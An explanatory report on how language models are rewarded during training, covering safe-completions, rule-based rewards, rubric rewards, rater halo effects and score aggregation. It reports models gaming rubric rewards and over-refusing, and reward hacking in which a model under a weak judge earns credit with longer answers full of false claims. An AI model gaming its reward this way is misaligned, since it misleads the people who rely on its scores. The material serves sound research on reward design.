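OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this could fail. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

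Safe-completions training judges the answer instead. OpenAI first tunes the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model then scores how well an answer complies with the written safety policy, and another scores its helpfulness. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and training multiplies them:

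reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. The scores below are invented for the locked-car question, assuming the policy forbids full instructions.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on finding a locksmith | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
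| General overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Unlike Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts, this formula gives a bare refusal a low reward. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the policy's constraints, but the last row shows that the product doesn't enforce a strict limit. An answer with a mild violation can still score highest if it is helpful enough, and only a safety score of zero rules an answer out.

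To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and used other models to grade the answers. The safe-completions model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so it rewards the same behaviour as the training did.

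As a more independent check, three to five human reviewers compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completions model's answers more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and also preferred them when asked which answer better balanced safety and helpfulness. The gain was mainly in helpfulness.

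OpenAI built safe-completions into its GPT-5 models. Yuan and colleagues point to a similar approach in Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card describes preferring responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, but it gives no explicit formula for combining separate scores. The paper *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing interest in training models to give safe, informative responses instead of bare refusals.

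People now seem to do less of the routine judging. For Llama 2 and Safe RLHF, people compared answers, and reward models learned from their choices. In safe-completions, a model judge filters the example answers, two reward models score answers during reinforcement learning, and model judges do most of the evaluation. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether people or models labelled the training data for those reward models.

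## Turning judgement into rules and rubrics

OpenAI's safe-completions reward depends on a written policy, because a reward model can score compliance only after someone has decided what counts as a violation. Developers can also break a policy, or any other standard of quality, into narrow yes-or-no questions. People then spend less time judging responses and more time writing the standard that a model uses to judge them.

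### Labelling one rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions with the help of web searches. They wanted its answers to be helpful, correct and harmless, and divided these goals into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Labellers dealt with a different rule in each conversation, so each rule is short and makes sense on its own.

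The starting model seldom produced harmful text unless users provoked it, so the researchers couldn't base the rules about harm on its mistakes. Instead, they used published lists of language model risks and consulted a legal expert about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice.

A labeller saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and reported whether it did. This produced failures that would rarely occur in ordinary conversations, and each label recorded which rule was being tested. The researchers used the labels to train a rule model, which takes a rule and a conversation and predicts whether the chatbot broke that rule. Because the rule is an input, one model can cover all 23 rules.

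Glaese and colleagues still used reward models trained on holistic preferences for general quality, and reinforcement learning combined their scores with the rule model's.

When labellers tried to make the trained chatbot break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. This figure depends on how hard they tried, and labellers judged whether their own attempts had succeeded. They also disagreed about some violations, partly because some rules were ambiguous.

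Sparrow's rules apply to one conversation at a time, so they don't cover harms that appear only across many conversations. For example, a chatbot could describe one group less favourably than another over thousands of answers without any single answer breaking the rule against stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues found that their training made Sparrow better at following the rules but could make such biases worse.

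### Letting a model check the rules

Sparrow's developers collected more than 14,000 labelled conversations, and adding a rule would have required more. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced most labelling of this kind with a model judge.

Gaps in the instructions to labellers can lead to mistakes in preference data. In one experiment, labellers ranked answers to requests about self-harm, and some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. To correct such a mistake, a developer may have to collect new labels. With written rules, the developer can edit a rule and run the judge again.

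The method predates safe-completions. Its policy assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or a full answer. The researchers wrote propositions, yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". For each type of response, rules specify which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

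Training adds these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned only about helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is usually the probability that a proposition is true, and each w is its weight. Some φs are instead the probability that the answer falls into a broader class, such as "ideal". The invented example below uses four propositions for a request that the model should refuse, with weights in brackets.

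| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Apologises (0.5) | Refuses (1.5) | Judgemental (−1) | Complies (−2) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.05 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Harmful instructions | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.50 |

On helpfulness alone, the harmful instructions would win. The propositions reverse the order and also separate the two refusals.

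The researchers fitted the weights without asking people to compare answers. For a given prompt, they specified what each answer should contain and had a model write them, perhaps one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer that complied. They therefore knew the correct ranking, and they chose weights that reproduced that ranking.

The researchers used human labels only to tune the judge. They labelled 518 answers themselves and adjusted the judge's instructions by hand so that its verdicts would match their labels. The largest judge they tried agreed with their labels 93.6% of the time, the second largest 74.8%, and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than a coin toss. They measured this on the same answers they had used to adjust the instructions, so accuracy on new answers may be lower.

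Mu and colleagues summarise the results with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness. The rule-based model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. The two were about equally safe, but human feedback had made the second model refuse more harmless requests. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so avoiding these refusals accounted for much of the rule-based model's lead.

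The method is designed for policies that already specify the right behaviour in detail. A developer can describe a good refusal in a few propositions that apply to thousands of prompts. But the content of a good medical answer depends on the question, so a fixed list of propositions can't describe it.

### A rubric for each prompt

The alternative is to write new criteria for every prompt. Arora, Wei and colleagues did this in *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well models handle conversations about health. Three of the researchers behind OpenAI's rule-based rewards were among its authors. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, or about ten per conversation. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues write in *Rubricon* (2026) that rubric collections like this can require hundreds of physicians.

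The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, communication and attention to context. Each criterion carries positive points if it describes something the answer should do and negative points if it describes a fault. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, so its decisions need to match those of physicians.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts from a different set of rubrics. They averaged the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge couldn't do well by passing everything. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.9, and the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the better judges fall within the range of agreement that HealthBench reports between people. A good model judge therefore seems to apply a medical criterion about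 as consistently as another expert would, but many individual verdicts remain in dispute.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to train models as well as test them, and has a language model write the criteria. This language model is given the question and a reference answer, and puts each criterion into one of four categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones cover reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style and extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes and omissions.

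The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, write it as

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The table applies this to the two answers about cooked rice from the start of this report, with invented weights.

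| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a safe storage time | Essential | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to reheat rice | Important | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Says whether rice freezes well | Important | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Has a friendly tone | Optional | 1 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | | 5/12 = 0.42 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

Training would favour answer B, whose storage time is dangerously long. *Rubrics as Rewards* says in its instructions that omitting an essential criterion invalidates the whole answer, but a weighted share doesn't enforce this, because an answer can make up the lost points on other criteria. Answer A would score higher only if the storage time had a weight above 7.

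The way a rubric's writer divides up a topic also affects the reward. Jin and colleagues use a rubric of 166 criteria to train a model that gives feedback on school essays. All the criteria have the same weight, so an aspect of quality that the rubric splits into many criteria counts for more than one it covers in a few.

### Who writes the criteria

Much of the recent evidence comes from Surge AI, Handshake AI and Scale AI, which all sell training data made by human experts and so have a commercial interest in the results.

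Surge AI argues for expert rubrics. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) asked experts to write demanding tasks, such as planning a schedule or drafting a business document, with 10 to 40 criteria for each. The experts first read several model answers and restated what the user wanted. If someone writes in fluent Spanish about an economics article and asks for help with their Spanish, a rubric that takes the request too literally might reward a beginner's vocabulary list.

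The experts also tested every criterion on the model judge. They graded a reference answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict. Then they edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The writer fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. A second expert reviewed each task, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

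A labeller comparing answers can react to the ones in front of them, but a rubric writer has to decide in advance what matters and word it so that a model will apply it correctly to future answers.

Mehta and colleagues used about 900 of these tasks to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and set its reward to the share of criteria it met. Without partial credit, the reward would often be zero, because a model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 95% of the time will meet all of them on only 36% of tasks.

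| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on new ComplexConstraints tasks | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Tasks passed on AdvancedIF, a benchmark from Meta | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The gains on the last two tests are more convincing because other teams wrote those tests. But Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't train the same model on the same tasks with model-written rubrics, so the experiment shows that expert rubrics can work as rewards, but not how much of the benefit comes from having experts write them. As indirect evidence, they cite *RubricBench* (2026), which found a gap of about 27 percentage points in accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics applied by the same judge.

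Handshake AI's Rubricon tries to narrow this gap without asking people to write criteria. A language model drafts five rubrics for a prompt, and a judge applies them to example answers from a strong model and a weak one. Each criterion gets a score that Tkachenko and colleagues call its edge:

edge = share of strong answers that meet it − share of weak answers that meet it

If 80% of the strong model's answers and 30% of the weak model's meet a criterion, the criterion's edge is 0.5. Rubricon keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge and then looks for gaps in it. In one step, a model writes a deliberately bad answer whose faults the rubric might miss, a second model looks for faults without seeing the rubric, and the faults it finds become new criteria. Finally, Rubricon deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

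The edge has its own weakness, because a stronger model isn't better in every way. If the stronger model's answers are wordier, a sound criterion that rewards brevity could have a negative edge and be discarded.

To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers to each prompt, once with Rubricon's rubric and once with an expert's. The average rank correlation across four benchmarks was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the next-best automatic method. On HealthBench, Rubricon's correlation was 0.39, even though it was given an expert's answer to each question when generating the rubric. Machine-written rubrics have improved, but they still often produce different rankings from expert ones.

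A training experiment gave a similar result. Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.5% higher on physicians' HealthBench criteria after training with Rubricon's rubrics than after training with those of the next-best automatic method. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't train a third model with the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the automatic rubrics are for training. They recommend that experts always review and improve machine-written rubrics, which would still take much less work than writing them from scratch.

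Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, automate rubric writing further with a system that searches for facts and common mistakes relevant to each prompt before it writes the criteria. In one version, the model in training does this itself. The first round improved its performance on exam-style reasoning but harmed its performance on research tasks, and two more rounds restored much of the balance between them. The quality of such a rubric depends on what the model can find and understand, so the criteria may miss the same points as the model's answers.

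### When the score rises but the answers get worse

The main objection to rubrics is that a model can learn to score well on them without giving better answers, which is a form of reward hacking. The fullest study of this is by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with rubrics from a large machine-written collection. For each subject, they did two training runs that differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini, which is weak, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but was not used in training.

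At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just begun to receive credit for and calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If an answer gained credit for criteria worth ten points and all three members rejected four of those points, the share would be 40%.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credit rejected by the panel |
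|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. The rejected share probably started high because a judge's random mistakes also appear as new credit, but they wouldn't explain why it grew. Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, showed the same pattern. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

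The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave credit when an answer met only some of a criterion's requirements, when it implied the required claim without stating it, or when it mentioned something on the same broad topic. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

Stopping earlier also helps, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell when to stop that doesn't require an outside judge. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how likely the model is to write the same answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, that likelihood approaches the likelihood with the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap between the two stopped shrinking or began to grow around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training score showed no sign of this.

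A second problem remained even when the judge applied the rubric well. The researchers asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but accuracy fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and the overall rating by 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria into those that required something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and those that checked for a fault, such as a false claim.

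| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something should be present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| A fault should be absent | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

A model rewarded this way can earn more reward by adding material. The medical model's answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer needs, but not every way in which an answer might mislead. Someone who compares two whole answers can object to a fault that nobody foresaw.

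The link between the type of criterion and the decline is only a correlation. The researchers ran each experiment once, and they didn't retrain the model with more criteria about faults to see whether that would prevent the decline. The instructions for the comparison without rubrics also told the panel to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that rubric training produced. A comparison by physicians would be stronger evidence.

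The strong judge still helped with this second problem. Across all runs, it reduced the fall in overall rating from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the medical model whose answers the panel liked less also improved on HealthBench, which gives about three-quarters of its weight to criteria that reward including something. A developer who tests a model only with rubrics could therefore mistake this decline for progress.

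Mehta and colleagues looked for reward hacking in their own training and found no systematic decline, but they relied on reading a sample of answers. Their tests of each criterion should reduce the judge's errors but do less to reveal faults that the rubric never mentions.

### Revising the rubric during training

A writer who can't foresee every fault could instead correct the rubric as the model's answers reveal flaws in it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) automates this. Fan and Yoon first trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The training score rose, but a panel of stronger judges found that the answers got worse. Expert-written criteria evidently don't prevent reward hacking when the judge is weak.

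In one example, a patient with a stent asked how often to go for check-ups and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit.

To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and removed the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Training compares several answers to the same prompt, so undeserved credit for one can change which answers it reinforces.

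In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that scores 1 for satisfaction but 0 for content gets 0 for that criterion.

Between stages of training, the system also rewrites criteria that the model's answers have shown to be ambiguous. For example, "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system keeps a revision only if the judge then agrees better with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. During training on HealthBench, it revised 45% of the criteria. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often, within limits that stop a minor point from outweighing an essential one.

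The table shows accuracy scores on a difficult part of HealthBench. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that MetaRubric also uses. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, fixed rubric | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO every time, but changing the algorithm brought most of the same gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences between the last two columns may be noise.

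Fan and Yoon also trained a new copy of Qwen3-4B with the final rubric from the start, and it scored only 9.0. They suggest that revising the rubric helps because the revisions follow the model's changing mistakes. If so, a developer can't write a better rubric once and reuse it for every model. Someone, or some system, has to keep revising it for as long as training continues.

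## Whether separate questions get separate judgements

A labeller who answers five questions about a response may be repeating one overall impression rather than making five separate judgements. If a labeller likes the friendly tone of the answer about cooked rice and so doesn't question the storage time it gives, their accuracy score will mostly reflect the tone.

Hyunwoo Kim's *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect* defines the halo effect as raters' tendency to give more similar ratings across criteria than they should. Even a perfect labeller's ratings for accuracy and clarity would be correlated, because a model that understands a subject will tend to get the facts right and explain them well.

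A general impression can also be useful evidence. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a paper on interviews, distinguishes valid from invalid halo and warns that suppressing halo can do more harm than good. A labeller who can't check a fact may reasonably trust a careful answer more than a muddled one. But this is reasonable only while style and accuracy go together, and a model trained on such ratings can learn the style without the accuracy.

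### Counting the dimensions in a set of ratings

A common sign of halo, according to Eckes and Jin (2022), is a high average correlation between scores on different criteria. If k ratings all have the same correlation ρ (rho) with one another, a rough gauge of how many separate dimensions they contain is

dimensions = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ²)

Five ratings with a correlation of 0.7 give 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.49), or about 1.7.

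The formula comes from principal component analysis, which Luo and colleagues used to find directions in preference data. If each of the five ratings has a variance of 1, the total variance is 5. If every pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.7, one direction has a variance of 3.8 and the other four have 0.3 each. The formula divides the square of the total, 25, by the sum of the squared variances of the five directions, 14.8, which gives about 1.7.

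| Correlation between ratings | 2 ratings | 5 ratings | 20 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair of questions has a correlation ρ of 0.7, the effective number of dimensions never exceeds 1/ρ², or about 2, however many questions the form has. HelpSteer2's ratings for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so together they amount to 1.06 dimensions.

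Counting dimensions from the correlations between ratings doesn't show why the ratings are correlated. A halo effect and a real link between accuracy and clarity can both produce a correlation of 0.7. Careless rating also makes the result look better, because five columns of random ratings would count as five full dimensions. The count also measures how ratings vary rather than how much the differences matter. Answers that are fluent, friendly and dangerously wrong may be so rare that they hardly affect the correlations, but a separate accuracy score should catch them.

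Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing one feature at a time. If they change only an essay's spelling, the quality of its argument stays the same, so any change in the rating for argument must come from the rater. Jansen and colleagues (2021) did this with 51 trainee teachers, who each marked four essays by learners of English. Adding spelling mistakes lowered the teachers' ratings for almost every other quality of the text.

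### How a confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran similar tests on answers from language models. In one, they showed labellers some answers written for a different prompt. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, so a correct recipe should still count as correct when the prompt asked for a news summary. Labellers rightly marked these answers as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, apparently because the answers seemed bad overall. They didn't report more problems with repetition, refusal or formatting, perhaps because those can be checked at a glance.

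In the main experiment, five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Some answers had no style instruction. One group of labellers checked the answers for seven types of error, another gave overall scores and a third rated the style.

The hidden instructions could also change how many mistakes the models made. Cautious answers, for example, tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues therefore carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group reported an error, excluding refusals.

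| Style instruction | Factual error, labellers | Factual error, researchers | Misrepresents the request, labellers | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Labellers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Labellers marked factual errors least often in assertive answers and most often in cautious ones, but the researchers found them in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, even though the labels came from a separate question about facts.

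The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so 12.5% and 24.6% come to roughly 6 and 14 answers, a difference that could be due to chance. They knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. But neither problem could easily explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Voting may explain part of that gap. In the first experiment, the researchers took the most common verdict from four labellers, so an error only one of them noticed didn't count. They describe the later setup as similar.

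Lack of time probably explains more. The instructions told labellers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and, where possible, to judge each type of error separately. But labellers earned £0.60 per pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they must usually have spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven types of error. Wu and colleagues' labellers had about six minutes per question and were given passages containing the answers, so they may have relied less on tone.

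These results make it less likely that a separate accuracy question will remove the bias in overall preferences. Assertiveness correlated with Hosking and colleagues' overall quality scores (0.68), and it also distorted answers to the accuracy question. In their first experiment, a refusal lowered the overall score by 0.95 points out of 5, while a factual error lowered it by only 0.35. A developer with separate scores could correct this by giving accuracy more weight, but if the accuracy score itself favours a confident tone, that would also reward the tone more.

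Agreement between labellers doesn't rule out this problem. In the first experiment, labellers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The researchers call this good, but people who trust the same confident tone will agree that an answer contains no errors. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how supervisors rate nurses, also warns that high agreement may reflect a shared bias. Several of the projects described earlier report higher agreement on narrow questions, but this doesn't prove that the labellers' judgements are more accurate.

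### When separate scores helped with images

Separate scores also have to cover the qualities that people care about. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with image generators, starting with about 5,000 generated images. Nine people rated each one from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a purpose such as a T-shirt or a presentation, and the average rating was the coarse feedback.

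Two automatic methods simulated the fine-grained feedback. PaLI, a vision-language model, answered yes-or-no questions about eight qualities, such as whether an image was distorted, bright or funny. The other method produced four scores for how well the image matched the objects, descriptions, actions and relations in the prompt. A fine-grained reward model learned to predict these scores and combined them in a weighted sum to predict the human rating. The coarse reward model predicted the human rating directly.

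The coarse model made better predictions on new images, even before the researchers accounted for the cost of collecting up to 12 extra labels per image. Collins and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. PaLI's answers may not match what people see, a weighted sum may be too simple, or averaging ratings given for different purposes may have made the target less clear. The extra feedback may also have had nothing to add. The fine-grained model was at a further disadvantage because its final step used only the 12 scores, so it missed anything people liked that those scores didn't cover.

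The researchers then had people compare 194 pairs of new images on which the two reward models strongly disagreed, with three people judging each pair. The coarse model had been better at predicting ratings, but its choices won about as many votes as the fine-grained model's (25.6% and 24.9%), and the other 49.5% of votes were "unsure". People were often even less certain when asked about each quality in a separate task. They were unsure which image was more chaotic 74% of the time and which was funnier 99% of the time. The eight separate questions took 186 seconds per pair in total, compared with 53 seconds for the overall choice.

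In the controlled condition, the researchers replaced human ratings with a decision tree that labelled each image good or bad by checking whether PaLI had classified it as photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. A reward model trained on those three qualities now beat one trained only on the good-or-bad label. Adding the other qualities helped little, and training on them alone made performance drop sharply.

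Fine-grained feedback won partly because the same simulated labels defined both the qualities and the target. The result still shows that separate scores can help a reward model learn when the list of qualities is right. Collins and colleagues think a wrong list may explain why fine-grained feedback lost in the first condition, since nobody knew which qualities had shaped the human ratings. They didn't test for a halo effect among labellers, because PaLI supplied the separate scores used in training.

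### Ways to keep judgements apart

One remedy is to give each question to different labellers, so that one person's opinion can't spread across several ratings of the same answer. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* recommends separate teams of raters, or an outside measure of performance, to distinguish separate qualities from a halo effect. But separate teams still read the same text, and a confident tone can sway all of them. Hosking and colleagues had different people judge errors, overall quality and style, and the bias remained. They did not divide the seven error questions among different people, so they tested this remedy only in part. Using separate labellers also means that more people must read each answer.

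A cheaper option is to ask one question per pass, so that a labeller rates a whole batch of answers for accuracy and later rates the same batch for tone. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, on university admissions, cites research in which scoring one component across all applicants reduced the halo effect, compared with scoring each application in full. This should help when an earlier rating influences the next one, but a labeller rating accuracy still notices the tone, which could affect the rating.

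Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found that the usual grid layout of a marking rubric itself produced ratings that looked like halo in a large writing test, which suggests trying different layouts before blaming the labellers. When Jansen and colleagues warned trainee teachers about the effect of spelling mistakes, the teachers' ratings became less biased. In *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment*, four of five specially trained raters showed no sign of halo. However, the analysis was designed to find unusual patterns in individual raters, so it could have missed a bias that all five shared.

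None of this helps a labeller who doesn't know whether a claim is true. Fact-checking tools address this problem more directly, and Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested one on model judges. The tool splits an answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. The judge sees the results before choosing between two answers. The researchers generated pairs of long factual answers and added errors to one of each pair, so that they knew which answer should win.

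| Judge | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked simply for the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, with detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Human labellers, leaving out ties | 77% | Not tested |

The tool greatly improved the judge that had simple instructions, but detailed instructions alone achieved most of the same gain. Findeis and colleagues didn't give the tool to people, so its effect on human labellers is unknown. It would at least do the searching that Hosking and colleagues' labellers had little time for. Careful checking by hand is slow. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes an accuracy check on which labellers agreed closely, but checking each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

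Developers can also ask for the overall verdict last, so that labellers don't commit to a winner and then adjust the narrower ratings to fit. Hosking and colleagues' error checkers gave their overall score last, but they still reported nonexistent errors in mismatched answers and missed real ones in assertive answers, probably because they had already formed an impression while reading.

The order may affect the overall verdict more than the narrower ratings. The error checkers' overall scores correlated more closely with almost every type of error than did the overall scores from people who had never seen the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for errors primes labellers to give those errors more weight. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, though, because the same people supplied both the error labels and the overall scores. Either way, a developer who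 wants to know what the list leaves out should get the overall verdict from people who haven't seen the list.

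## Combining the scores during training

A developer with several scores still has to combine them into one number, because reinforcement learning needs a single measure of which answers to make more likely. The rule for combining them determines how far a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another.

### Five rules for the same two answers

Of the two answers about cooked rice, answer A scored 5 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 3 for tone. Answer B, which gave a dangerously long storage time, scored 2, 5 and 5.

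| Aggregation rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 10 | 12 | B |
| Sum with accuracy counted twice | 15 | 14 | A |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Product | 30 | 50 | B |
| Gate: the sum if accuracy is at least 4, otherwise zero | 10 | 0 | A |

Fine-Grained RLHF and ArmoRM use a weighted sum, which lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. Here A wins only if accuracy has more than 1.67 times the weight of each of the other two qualities. Taking the lowest score produces a tie, because A's score for thin coverage is the same as B's score for dangerous advice. Multiplying the scores penalizes unbalanced answers more than adding them does, but A would win only if B's accuracy score were below 1.2.

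The gate makes accuracy a requirement, which suits this example, but small errors in the accuracy score matter a great deal near the threshold. An answer that scores 3.9 for accuracy gets zero instead of the full credit it would get at 4. If every sampled answer fails, they all get zero, so training can't favour the one that came closest to passing.

A constraint like the one in Safe RLHF applies to an average over many answers. Suppose the developer maximises the sum but requires an average accuracy of at least 4. The best policy for this prompt then gives answer A to two-thirds of users and answer B, which contains the dangerous advice, to the other third, making the average exactly 4.

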